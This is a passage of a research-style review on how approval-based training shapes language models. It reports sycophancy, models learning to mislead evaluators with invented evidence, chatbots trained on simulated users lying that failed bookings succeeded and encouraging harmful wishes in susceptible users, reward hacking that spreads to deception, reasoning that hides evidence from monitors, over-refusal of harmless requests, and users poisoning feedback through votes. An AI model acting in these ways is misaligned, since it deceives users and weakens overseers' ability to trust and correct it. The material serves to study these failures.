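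The bias in the reward must come from the reward model's training comparisons, specifically those between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the bias depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in these mixed pairs. Suppose they prefer it 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is blatant. The average is then −0.11, so the reward favours correction even though raters usually lean towards agreement, because the few firm rejections outweigh the many mild preferences.

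Raters may prefer answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief because they share it, or simply because agreement seems supportive. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person holds the belief in question. Users who give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings judge answers to their own prompts, as did the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 data collection. Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly, though it could easily be tested by having independent raters judge the same answers.

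To see how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a false suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

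The researchers then applied best-of-n selection to a model's ordinary answers. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its predecessor across all the prompts. The experiment confirms the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size in commercial products, whose reward models are private. The answers used to measure the bias were also written on request, and may differ from those a model would produce unprompted.

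A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a prompt is β log(m₁/m₀), or 0.44 in the example with β at 0.1. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to endorse a belief through selective framing that the detector classifies as neutral.

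### How common sycophancy is, and its effects on users

Researchers can check a factual answer for errors, but when a user asks for personal advice, a model can flatter them without stating anything false. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls this social sycophancy. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the model might reply that they did what was right for them, which contradicts the user's stated belief but still tells them what they want to hear.

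The researchers tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They used an AI judge to find the answers that took an explicit position on what the user had done, and calculated the share of those that affirmed it.

| Test material | Models' average | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 47% above the human rate | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes | 51% | 0% |
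| 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions | 47% | None |

The "47% above the human rate" appears to mean percentage points, because the paper labels its results with the difference from the human rate. The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong. Models therefore contradicted the voters in about half of these disputes. Reddit voters aren't an authority on ethics, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human answers probably reflect American norms.

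These percentages also leave out answers that took no explicit side, which were apparently the majority. The median model's rate is based on 885 answers to the requests for advice and 1,432 to the statements about harmful actions. Models may therefore have explicitly approved of a harmful action in only about a tenth of all answers. The researchers report that their findings hold when they also count implicit approval. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to their successors.

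Cheng and colleagues next ran two experiments on the effects of sycophancy. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit voters had found the user in the wrong, and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the voters. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

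| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −0.49 (10%) |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. Its replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, which may partly explain why users became less willing to make amends.

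Neither experiment had a group that received no advice, so the difference could arise because flattery made people surer of themselves, because frank replies made them less sure, or both. The researchers also measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone apologised. The comparison between the two versions is still the relevant one for training, because a developer has to choose which kind of answer to reinforce. Relying on these ratings would lead a developer to reinforce the version that left people less willing to repair a relationship.

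After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI wrote that, as one remedy, it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If it measured satisfaction by whether users come back, flattery might still score well, because users are willing to return to models that flatter them.

### Wrong answers that look right

Users can at least see flattery. Their approval is less reliable when they can't check the answer, because an argument that only looks sound gets as much approval as a sound one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to real people.

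One task was to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. For this task, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model twice, once with a reward model that imitated human verdicts on such arguments and once with a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For the other task, programming, the reward depended on only the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

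The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students experienced in Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
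|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. They didn't seem to be making less effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

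The trained model's arguments were more consistent than the original model's, and it invented evidence that evaluators found more persuasive. On one question about academic publishing, it supported the wrong option with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the original model's program failed the evaluator's own check.

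When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause, but critics argue that the flaws were artificial. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the result to major bugs in the training set-up. They found that the code cut the passages so short that, in nearly nine cases out of ten, the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and that the reward model didn't see the passage at all. Training under these conditions could teach the model to give convincing answers, but not correct ones.

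Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from about half to over 70%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other improvements, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment, in which the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. In a published reply, Wen and colleagues said the missing passages were deliberate, meant to imitate raters who lack time to check long texts, and pointed out that such cuts are common in training software.

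The finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands, since the critics didn't dispute what the evaluators did. But the criticism does undermine the claim that standard training produces this effect. Developers who can give the policy and the reward model the whole passage should do so, which may remove the problem. The experiment is a credible warning for cases where neither model can see enough to establish the truth, such as when a research assistant summarises documents that it could only partly open and that its user will never open.

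### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied agreement, concealment and persuasion in one set of experiments. They had a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters talk to users simulated by language models. The simulated users' ratings stood in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The researchers trained the model to produce more conversations like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

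| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out its dangers |
| Booking | No mention that the booking system had failed | To lie that the booking had succeeded, ignore the failure or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A good mood after the user had taken a harmful step, such as trying smoking | To play down the risks so that more users took the step |
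| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, the model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed it.

In these first runs, the researchers assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy. They therefore made most of the simulated therapy users independent people who gave sounder feedback, and the rest gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes only in the susceptible group, even when that group made up 2% of users. It could recognise these users from details of their background, and the effect persisted when the researchers removed the explicit statement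 that they were gullible.

Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while everyone else approves only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns approval from 98% of users, and giving everyone encouragement earns it from 2%, but a policy that gives each group what it approves of earns it from everyone. The formula for the best policy applies to each prompt separately, so the incentive to treat susceptible users differently is just as strong when there are few of them. A small group only gives training fewer examples to learn from. The whole gain over giving everyone sound advice comes from that 2%, so it would barely change an average over all users.

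Training on simulated approval often left scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, so these standard tests missed the problem too. When 2% of therapy users were susceptible, for example, the trained model scored the same as the original.

#### Why safety data and AI filters helped only partly

The researchers first mixed examples from two public safety datasets into the training data. This improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when the safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. A likely reason is that these examples resembled the benchmarks more than they resembled the conversations with susceptible users. A model can learn to refuse a stranger's dangerous request and still encourage someone whose background suggests they will welcome encouragement.

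They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught much of the bad behaviour, but the model still learned it from borderline conversations the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings but left its incentive to avoid bad ratings in place. The model then learned to discourage users from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That reply contains no false statement, and a judge who sees it alone could take it for ordinary concern.

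#### Whether simulated users are realistic

An obvious objection is that the users were simulated. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and they wrote the instructions that determined what the users would reward. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because the users always had a good experience after making the harmful choice.

Williams and colleagues reply that the simulation needs to be accurate only for a small minority, since the model learned to target 2% of users. Some real people do want validation, most rate an answer before its consequences appear, and nobody can see a failed booking that the chatbot doesn't mention. The researchers also cite Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. Critics have since weakened that support, including Micah Carroll, who shared first authorship of the simulation study.

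The reply is strongest for the false bookings, because any user who can't see the error may thank the chatbot. It is less convincing for targeted encouragement, because the simulated users supplied ratings far more reliably than real ones do. If 2% of users were susceptible and only one message in a thousand received a rating, roughly the rate of heart reactions at Meta, a million messages would yield about 20 ratings from susceptible users. Those ratings would cover many topics, and some would be accidental. A very large service might still collect enough for training to pick up the pattern, but the experiment can't show how many ratings that would take.

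The study therefore demonstrates that training can produce targeted manipulation when the feedback rewards it. It doesn't estimate how often deployed chatbots manipulate people. Its methods also date from 2024, and the researchers expected stronger training algorithms to make such manipulation more effective.

### What users' approval can still reveal

Williams and colleagues advise against training on user feedback. But users have information that paid raters and AI judges lack, such as whether advice fitted their circumstances or a suggested repair worked. OpenAI says its thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognised the fault in GPT-4o two days after the rollout.

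Raters' approval can also discourage flattery. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, and selecting answers by their scores made the model more truthful on those prompts. Abandoning human preferences would also remove this pressure towards truthfulness. Evaluators made many mistakes in the programming task used by Wen and colleagues, but their verdicts still had a correlation of 0.49 with correctness. This is too weak to justify heavy optimisation, but the verdicts would still help a developer find faulty answers.

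Developers may therefore want to use complaints and praise differently. They can find the cause of a thumbs-down before changing the reward, whereas automatically rewarding every thumbs-up reinforces whatever earned it without identifying what that was. Complaints are also biased, since users may reject a correct answer because they dislike it, so someone has to check whether the answer was wrong.

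The timing and wording of a request for feedback also affect whether misleading users wins approval. If a chatbot asks "Was this helpful?" just after falsely claiming to have booked a flight, it will get approval for a booking it never made. Asking a week later whether the ticket arrived would expose the lie. Waiting would help less if the chatbot had wrongly assured someone that they were right in a quarrel, because they may be just as convinced a week later.

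## How a rewarded habit spreads beyond where it was rewarded

Training rewards a model's answers to particular prompts, but the habits it reinforces don't always stay there. When a rewarded habit appears where nobody rewarded it, this is spillover. It can go in four directions:

- To other prompts: a chatbot rewarded for joking when its instructions ask for playfulness starts joking in answers to sober questions.
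- To other tasks: a model trained to sound warm makes more mistakes on medical questions.
- To other parts of the output: a reward for pleasing answers changes the written reasoning that comes before them.
- To later models: a new model picks up a habit from text that an older one wrote.

According to the formula for the best policy, a habit rewarded on one prompt should not spread to others, because the formula treats each prompt separately. In real training, habits can spread in two ways. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that suits one prompt can affect the rest. Developers also train new models on text from earlier ones, and that text contains the earlier models' habits.

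### How shared parameters carry a habit

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use an equation from earlier work to describe the first channel. For a small training step, the change in the log-probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to

(1/N) Σ Cov[ r(x′, y′), K ]

The sum runs over all N training prompts x′, and the covariance is taken over the answers y′ that the policy gives to each. K measures how much a step that makes y′ more probable at x′ also makes y more probable at x. If the model had separate parameters for each prompt, K would be zero between different prompts and a habit couldn't spread from one to another. Because the parameters are shared, reinforcing "goblin" in a playful answer probably makes the word a little more likely in an answer about tax.

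The same equation allows the opposite effect, in which training on one prompt makes a habit less common everywhere. This happens when answers with the habit score below the average for that prompt, because training discourages such answers.

Li and colleagues tested this on a very small model, with about 100,000 parameters, that learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the program that checked its answers accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In one version every problem had a different wrong answer, and in another all 64 had the same one. The checker made the same number of mistakes in both versions.

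| | Wrong answers among those accepted | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | – |
| Each problem accepts a different wrong answer | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| All problems accept the same wrong answer | 16.0% | 84.0% |

When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference, so the contrast came from sharing parameters. With shared parameters, when a wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training on the other 63 suppressed it.

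The rise to 16.0% is uncertain, because the ten runs ended anywhere between 2% and 56%. With training steps three times as large, the shared wrong answer rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. The direction of the effect can thus depend on a technical setting unrelated to the criterion.

This experiment used an exact criterion and a toy model, so it shows that a habit can spread this way but not how strong the effect would be in a chatbot. It does suggest why vague criteria are poor at containing a habit. A wrong product loses reward on every problem whose checker rejects it, but a stray joke in an answer about tax may lose none if the judge looks only at whether the tax advice is helpful.

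### OpenAI's goblins

The most detailed public case of spillover from a vague criterion is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI first saw it clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for them too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

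The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words came from. Many were in answers to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. The part of its instructions that OpenAI published described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who was enthusiastic about truth, philosophy and the scientific method. The mentor was to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and avoid taking itself too seriously, but the published part did not mention goblins.

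Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy answer therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as a non-Nerdy answer. Some of this difference did not come from the reward, since the instructions asked for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with the words higher.

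That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. To see whether the habit spread, OpenAI tracked the words during training both with and without the instructions. Mentions without the instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. A habit can spread this way and still look peculiar to one personality, because the same proportional increase adds far fewer mentions where the starting rate is low. For example, if 1 in 100 Nerdy answers and 1 in 7,800 others mentioned a goblin at first, and both rates tripled, they would become 3 in 100 and 3 in 7,800.

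OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have carried the words further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic appears more often in the answers the model produces during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

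OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training examples containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers from the comparison. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with the two words. On further investigation, OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

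As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*.

#### What OpenAI's evidence leaves open

OpenAI published relative changes but no absolute rates. A rise of 175% could take "goblin" from 4 answers in a million to 11, or from 4 in a thousand to 11. OpenAI also didn't say how many datasets it had audited or how much higher the answers with goblins scored. Either a small but consistent advantage or a large one could produce the 76.2%.

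OpenAI also did not report retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would be the most direct test. Without that comparison, something else in training, such as fine-tuning examples that already contained goblins, could explain why the words became more common with and without the personality at the same time. The reward favoured the words, so it is the most likely starting point, but the spread from Nerdy answers to others is an inference. OpenAI writes only that the evidence suggests it.

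It is also unclear how GPT-5.5 learned the tic. The model could have learned it from the personality's reward, from older models' answers in its fine-tuning data, or from both. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, but OpenAI may still have trained it with that reward. OpenAI didn't publish what share of the fine-tuning data contained the words, or how much each source contributed. The fall in mentions after March doesn't show which source was responsible, because retiring the personality removed the answers in which most goblins appeared, regardless of how the model was trained.

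Other verbal tics are also only partly explained. For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in text from the version fine-tuned partly on human preferences. Juzek and Ward then showed people pairs of abstracts that were similar in content and length but had different numbers of such words. Readers chose the version with more of them 52.4% of the time.

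That is a reward gap of about 0.1, which could in principle spread such words widely if β is small. But the two Llama models also differed in other parts of their training, and the readers judged whole abstracts rather than single words.

It is hard to tell whether newer models have fewer tics. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed research and public discussion up to 1 October 2026. They found both recent complaints about dense wording, strained metaphors and repeated explanations and praise for clearer prose, but few comparable measurements of the newest models.

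### How a habit reaches later models

Training a new model to imitate an old one's answers can also weaken the KL penalty. The new model starts out with the old one's habits, and the penalty only discourages drift from that starting point.

In the earlier farewell example, training with a β of 0.05 could raise farewells from 1% of answers to about 36%. If the next model starts at 36% and receives the same reward, training could raise the rate to 97%. Two such rounds have the same effect as one round with β halved. If the developer removes the reward before the second round, the best policy still uses farewells in 36% of answers, because the penalty now applies to moving away from the habit. This calculation assumes that the new model copies the old answers exactly, but it shows why OpenAI had reason to filter its data as well as remove the reward.

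A filter can only remove habits the developer knows to look for, and the model that writes the training data may have many others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained a small Llama model on datasets written by three other models and measured its traits before and after. Its traits tended to shift towards those of the model that wrote the data. The correlation between the shift and the writing model's difference from the original Llama was 0.90 for one writing model and 0.71 for another. For the third it was 0.38, which was no better than chance.

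A policy can even pick up a preference from a judge that only scores its text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of invented syllables or numbers, under rules that excluded the names of the tested animals. The judge was a copy of the same starting model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal, such as elephants. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. After 80 training steps, Kim and Choi compared the trained model's preference between two animals with that of a model whose judge had preferred the other animal.

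The experiments established a shift towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals. Removing the difference between the two judges' scores eliminated the shift. Judges built on a different family of models produced no detectable transfer.

A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by only about 7%, and the animals that the models actually named barely changed. The scores didn't reflect any criterion for a good list, so the experiment doesn't show how vagueness affects spillover. The practical lesson is only that a developer can't find everything a judge passes on by reading the rewarded answers. Kim and Choi report that the same method also passed on undesirable dispositions from judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers.

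### How much reaches other traits and tasks

Changes in a model's general character are hard to measure. In their main experiment, Hunter and colleagues tried to do this systematically. They chose 24 traits, including sycophancy, agreeableness, risk-taking and power-seeking, and wrote at least 100 test questions for each. They then pushed three models towards one trait at a time and measured all the others.

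One of the four methods was reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward, as in training on a loose criterion such as "agreeable". The judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the target trait. Training used ten prompts at a time, with eight answers to each, and lasted at most 15 steps. The other methods were supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers, instructions in the prompt, and examples in the prompt.

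The researchers defined spillover from trait A to trait B as the change in B's score after pushing the model towards A. They put all scores on a common scale based on standard deviations. On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the target trait, and this ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 across methods and models. Larger changes in the target tended to come with larger spillover, so much longer training could spread a habit further in absolute terms.

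Training one behaviour could change others in unexpected directions. Supervised fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, and training models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. Neither experiment used a reward. Reinforcement learning produced a different pattern of spillover, so it is risky to use the results of either method to predict those of the other.

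Much of the change also had little to do with the target trait. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on data meant to encourage no particular trait, the traits of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, still moved about half as far as in typical spillover. This model tended to drift back towards its pre-trained version whatever trait it was learning. So if a chatbot behaves worse after training for playfulness, the cause may be that further training undid some of its earlier fine-tuning. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers ran each combination only once. The same judge also supplied the rewards and measured the spillover, although a second judge gave very similar scores to a sample of answers.

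Spillover can also affect whether answers are correct. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while conveying the same content. They fine-tuned five models on these replies and then asked them questions with known answers. As a control, they trained two of the models on direct, emotionally neutral versions of the same replies.

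| Test | Rise in errors after warm training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 |
| General factual questions | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 points higher than the originals', after adjustment for differences between models and tests. The gap reached 11.9 points when users said they were sad. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models gave shorter answers, but this explained very little of the difference.

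Nearly all the models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the damage.

"Warm" is a vague criterion, and this experiment shows that changing a model's manner can also change the substance of its answers. The models learned from examples and received no reward for warmth, so the experiment doesn't show that approval caused the change. Two of the original models also made more mistakes when the researchers instructed them to be warm, though the effect was smaller and less consistent. So part of the loss in accuracy seems to come with the warm style itself, whether a developer introduces it through training or a prompt.

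### Refusing harmless requests

Refusals learned in harmlessness training may spread in a similar way. In Anthropic's early work, the prompts for this training were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and refusing is often the safest reply to such a prompt. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process is harmless but shares words with harmful requests. If the reward never covers such questions, that part of training doesn't teach the model to answer them instead of refusing.

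*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes over-refusal as refusing benign requests that sound sensitive. It measures this with 962 prompts from the OR-Bench test and 214 from the XSTest test, and counts indirect refusals as well as open ones. Current models seem to have learned to handle the best-known over-refusal tests, so these tests now reveal little. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on thousands of prompts from public test sets and found the classic over-refusal sets "close to saturated".

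Refusals are also uncommon in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 100,000 English prompts that people had sent to a chatbot, and used an AI judge to classify the responses.

| Model | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 2.3% | 94.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2.7% | 94.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.3% | 93.6% |

Most of the remaining responses changed the subject of the request or asked for clarification. Some of the refusals may have been appropriate, because harmful prompts may have remained in the sample after its compilers removed toxic ones.

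Beam is over-cautious in a limited way. On separate tests, it complied less often with harmless requests that touched on dangerous subjects, but its low refusal rate in ordinary use suggests that this caution, whatever its cause, stayed close to subjects where refusals are sometimes right. This is reassuring for the average user, but less so for people such as toxicologists, whose harmless questions regularly touch on those subjects.

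These percentages don't measure how much harmlessness training contributed, because they describe finished models, and a developer may have corrected an earlier excess of refusals with further training. A controlled test would train copies of one starting model with and without the harmlessness reward, then give both the same harmless requests. A low refusal rate can also mean that a model accepts requests it should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026), which argues that refusal rates misrank models on biology prompts, therefore includes 15 requests that a safe model should turn down.

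### From the answer to the reasoning before it

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. They may choose not to base the reward on it, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to write such reasoning even when it goes on to misbehave.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that training may affect a model's reasoning even when only its answers are rewarded. The same parameters usually produce both, so a reward for answers that look good could also affect the reasoning. If people see the reasoning when they rate answers, it can also influence their ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings could then carry that influence into training, even if it never reads the reasoning.

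A rewarded habit can also spread in a simpler way, because reinforcement learning usually makes a whole output more or less probable according to the reward for its final answer. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem, and the judge prefers praise. Outputs whose reasoning notes that the rhymes are weak will more often end in criticism and get lower rewards. Training will then discourage that observation along with the criticism, even though no judge has scored the reasoning. Someone who later reads the reasoning to check for flattery will find less evidence of it.

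To close both routes through the policy's training, a developer would have to reinforce only the answer and use separate parameters for the reasoning. This would have a drawback, because rewards for correct answers also make reasoning more useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* presents the spread as a possibility and doesn't measure it. Its direction can't be assumed either, since shared parameters suppressed some habits and amplified others in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The argument applies to any reward on answers, but a vague criterion gives it more scope, because a judge of "helpfulness" may reward a pleasing manner that hides doubt, while a mathematical checker doesn't assess tone.

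### From reward exploits to wider misbehaviour

Some habits are more worrying because they may change how a model treats people in general. Hunter and colleagues recount that fine-tuning models to write insecure code can produce bad behaviour in many unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reward hacking on real coding problems similarly generalised to deceptive behaviour.

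These two results show that a narrow habit can lead to broader ones, but they don't show that padding or flattery would do the same, because neither involved a vague approval criterion. The model learned to write insecure code from examples, and programming tasks usually have exact tests.

There are two main explanations for why a rewarded habit spreads. Wang and colleagues suggest in their survey that a model which repeatedly exploits a reward learns a transferable strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. If so, a model could learn the same strategy from exploiting a vague judge as from exploiting a test. The other explanation is that fine-tuning selects one of the many characters the model learned to imitate in pre-training. A model trained to cheat would then behave like someone who cheats, and who might also lie.

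The second idea gives some reason to worry about flattery. Across the models that Hunter and colleagues trained or prompted, sycophancy tended to rise and fall with narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence. This pattern appeared in all three models they started from. However, it is a correlation in answers to test questions and doesn't show that rewarding flattery leads to harmful actions. Correlations between traits in people also predicted the spillover from supervised fine-tuning only modestly, with a rank correlation of 0.32.

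#### Reversing or containing the spread

Wider misbehaviour is sometimes easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that when a model had become misaligned after training on insecure code, fine-tuning it on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment, even when the answers came from a different subject. The paper limits this claim to this kind of misalignment and describes other cases in which misbehaviour survived later safety training. In a version of GPT-4o trained only to be helpful, fine-tuning on harmless human-written data even amplified an existing tendency to recommend suicide unprompted.

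Developers can also try to confine a habit during training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, the wider misbehaviour appeared only with the trigger. In inoculation prompting, which builds on a similar idea, developers change the training prompts to ask explicitly for the unwanted behaviour. The behaviour then follows from the request, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Hunter and colleagues cite two studies in which this method reduced emergent misalignment.

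*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied unsafe behaviour to an invented word. On a multiple-choice personality test, the model scored low for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy when its instructions didn't include the word, but all three scores rose to near the top of the scale when they did. The low scores are encouraging, but such a test can't rule out that another cue would bring the behaviour back.

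The goblins are a puzzle for this approach, because OpenAI rewarded playfulness only when the instructions asked for it, and the creature words apparently spread anyway. They may have spread because the published instructions asked for playful language but not for goblins. Training could then have tied the jokes to the instructions but made the creature words a general habit. OpenAI could test this by repeating the training with instructions that ask for goblins by name, then counting how often goblins appear without those instructions.

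## How users, raters and developers game approval signals

The people whose approval shapes a model sometimes have aims other than judging its answers. A user may vote for a false answer to spread it, a rater may click at random to finish sooner, and a developer may tune a model to win votes on a public website. A vague criterion makes this hard to catch, because people can defend almost any verdict under it.

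A developer can look for raters who click at random by comparing their choices with its own. If honest raters agree with the developer 95% of the time, as they might on a precise criterion, 11 comparisons are enough to tell the two kinds apart with at most a 5% chance of misclassifying either. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time in 2022. At that rate, the developer would need about 160 comparisons per rater, and a rater who is dishonest about only one subject would be even harder to find.

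Gaming an approval signal means deliberately trying to steer it, or taking payment for a judgement one never made. Sincere feedback can also mislead a model, and the recorded click looks the same in both cases. Users who ended a pleasant chat with a heart were sincere, but Meta's model learned from them to say goodbye too often. They also gave hearts to factual answers that seemed correct, yet Han and colleagues found that the resulting reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

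### Votes cast to steer a model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user's votes can still influence a model when mixed with everyone else's, and whether they can change more than its style. The study used two open models of 7 billion parameters. The attacker was an ordinary user who could write prompts and vote answers up or down, but couldn't write the answers. The attacker got the model to make a false claim some of the time and voted for the answers that contained it. The researchers mixed 200 such examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and fine-tuned the model on them.

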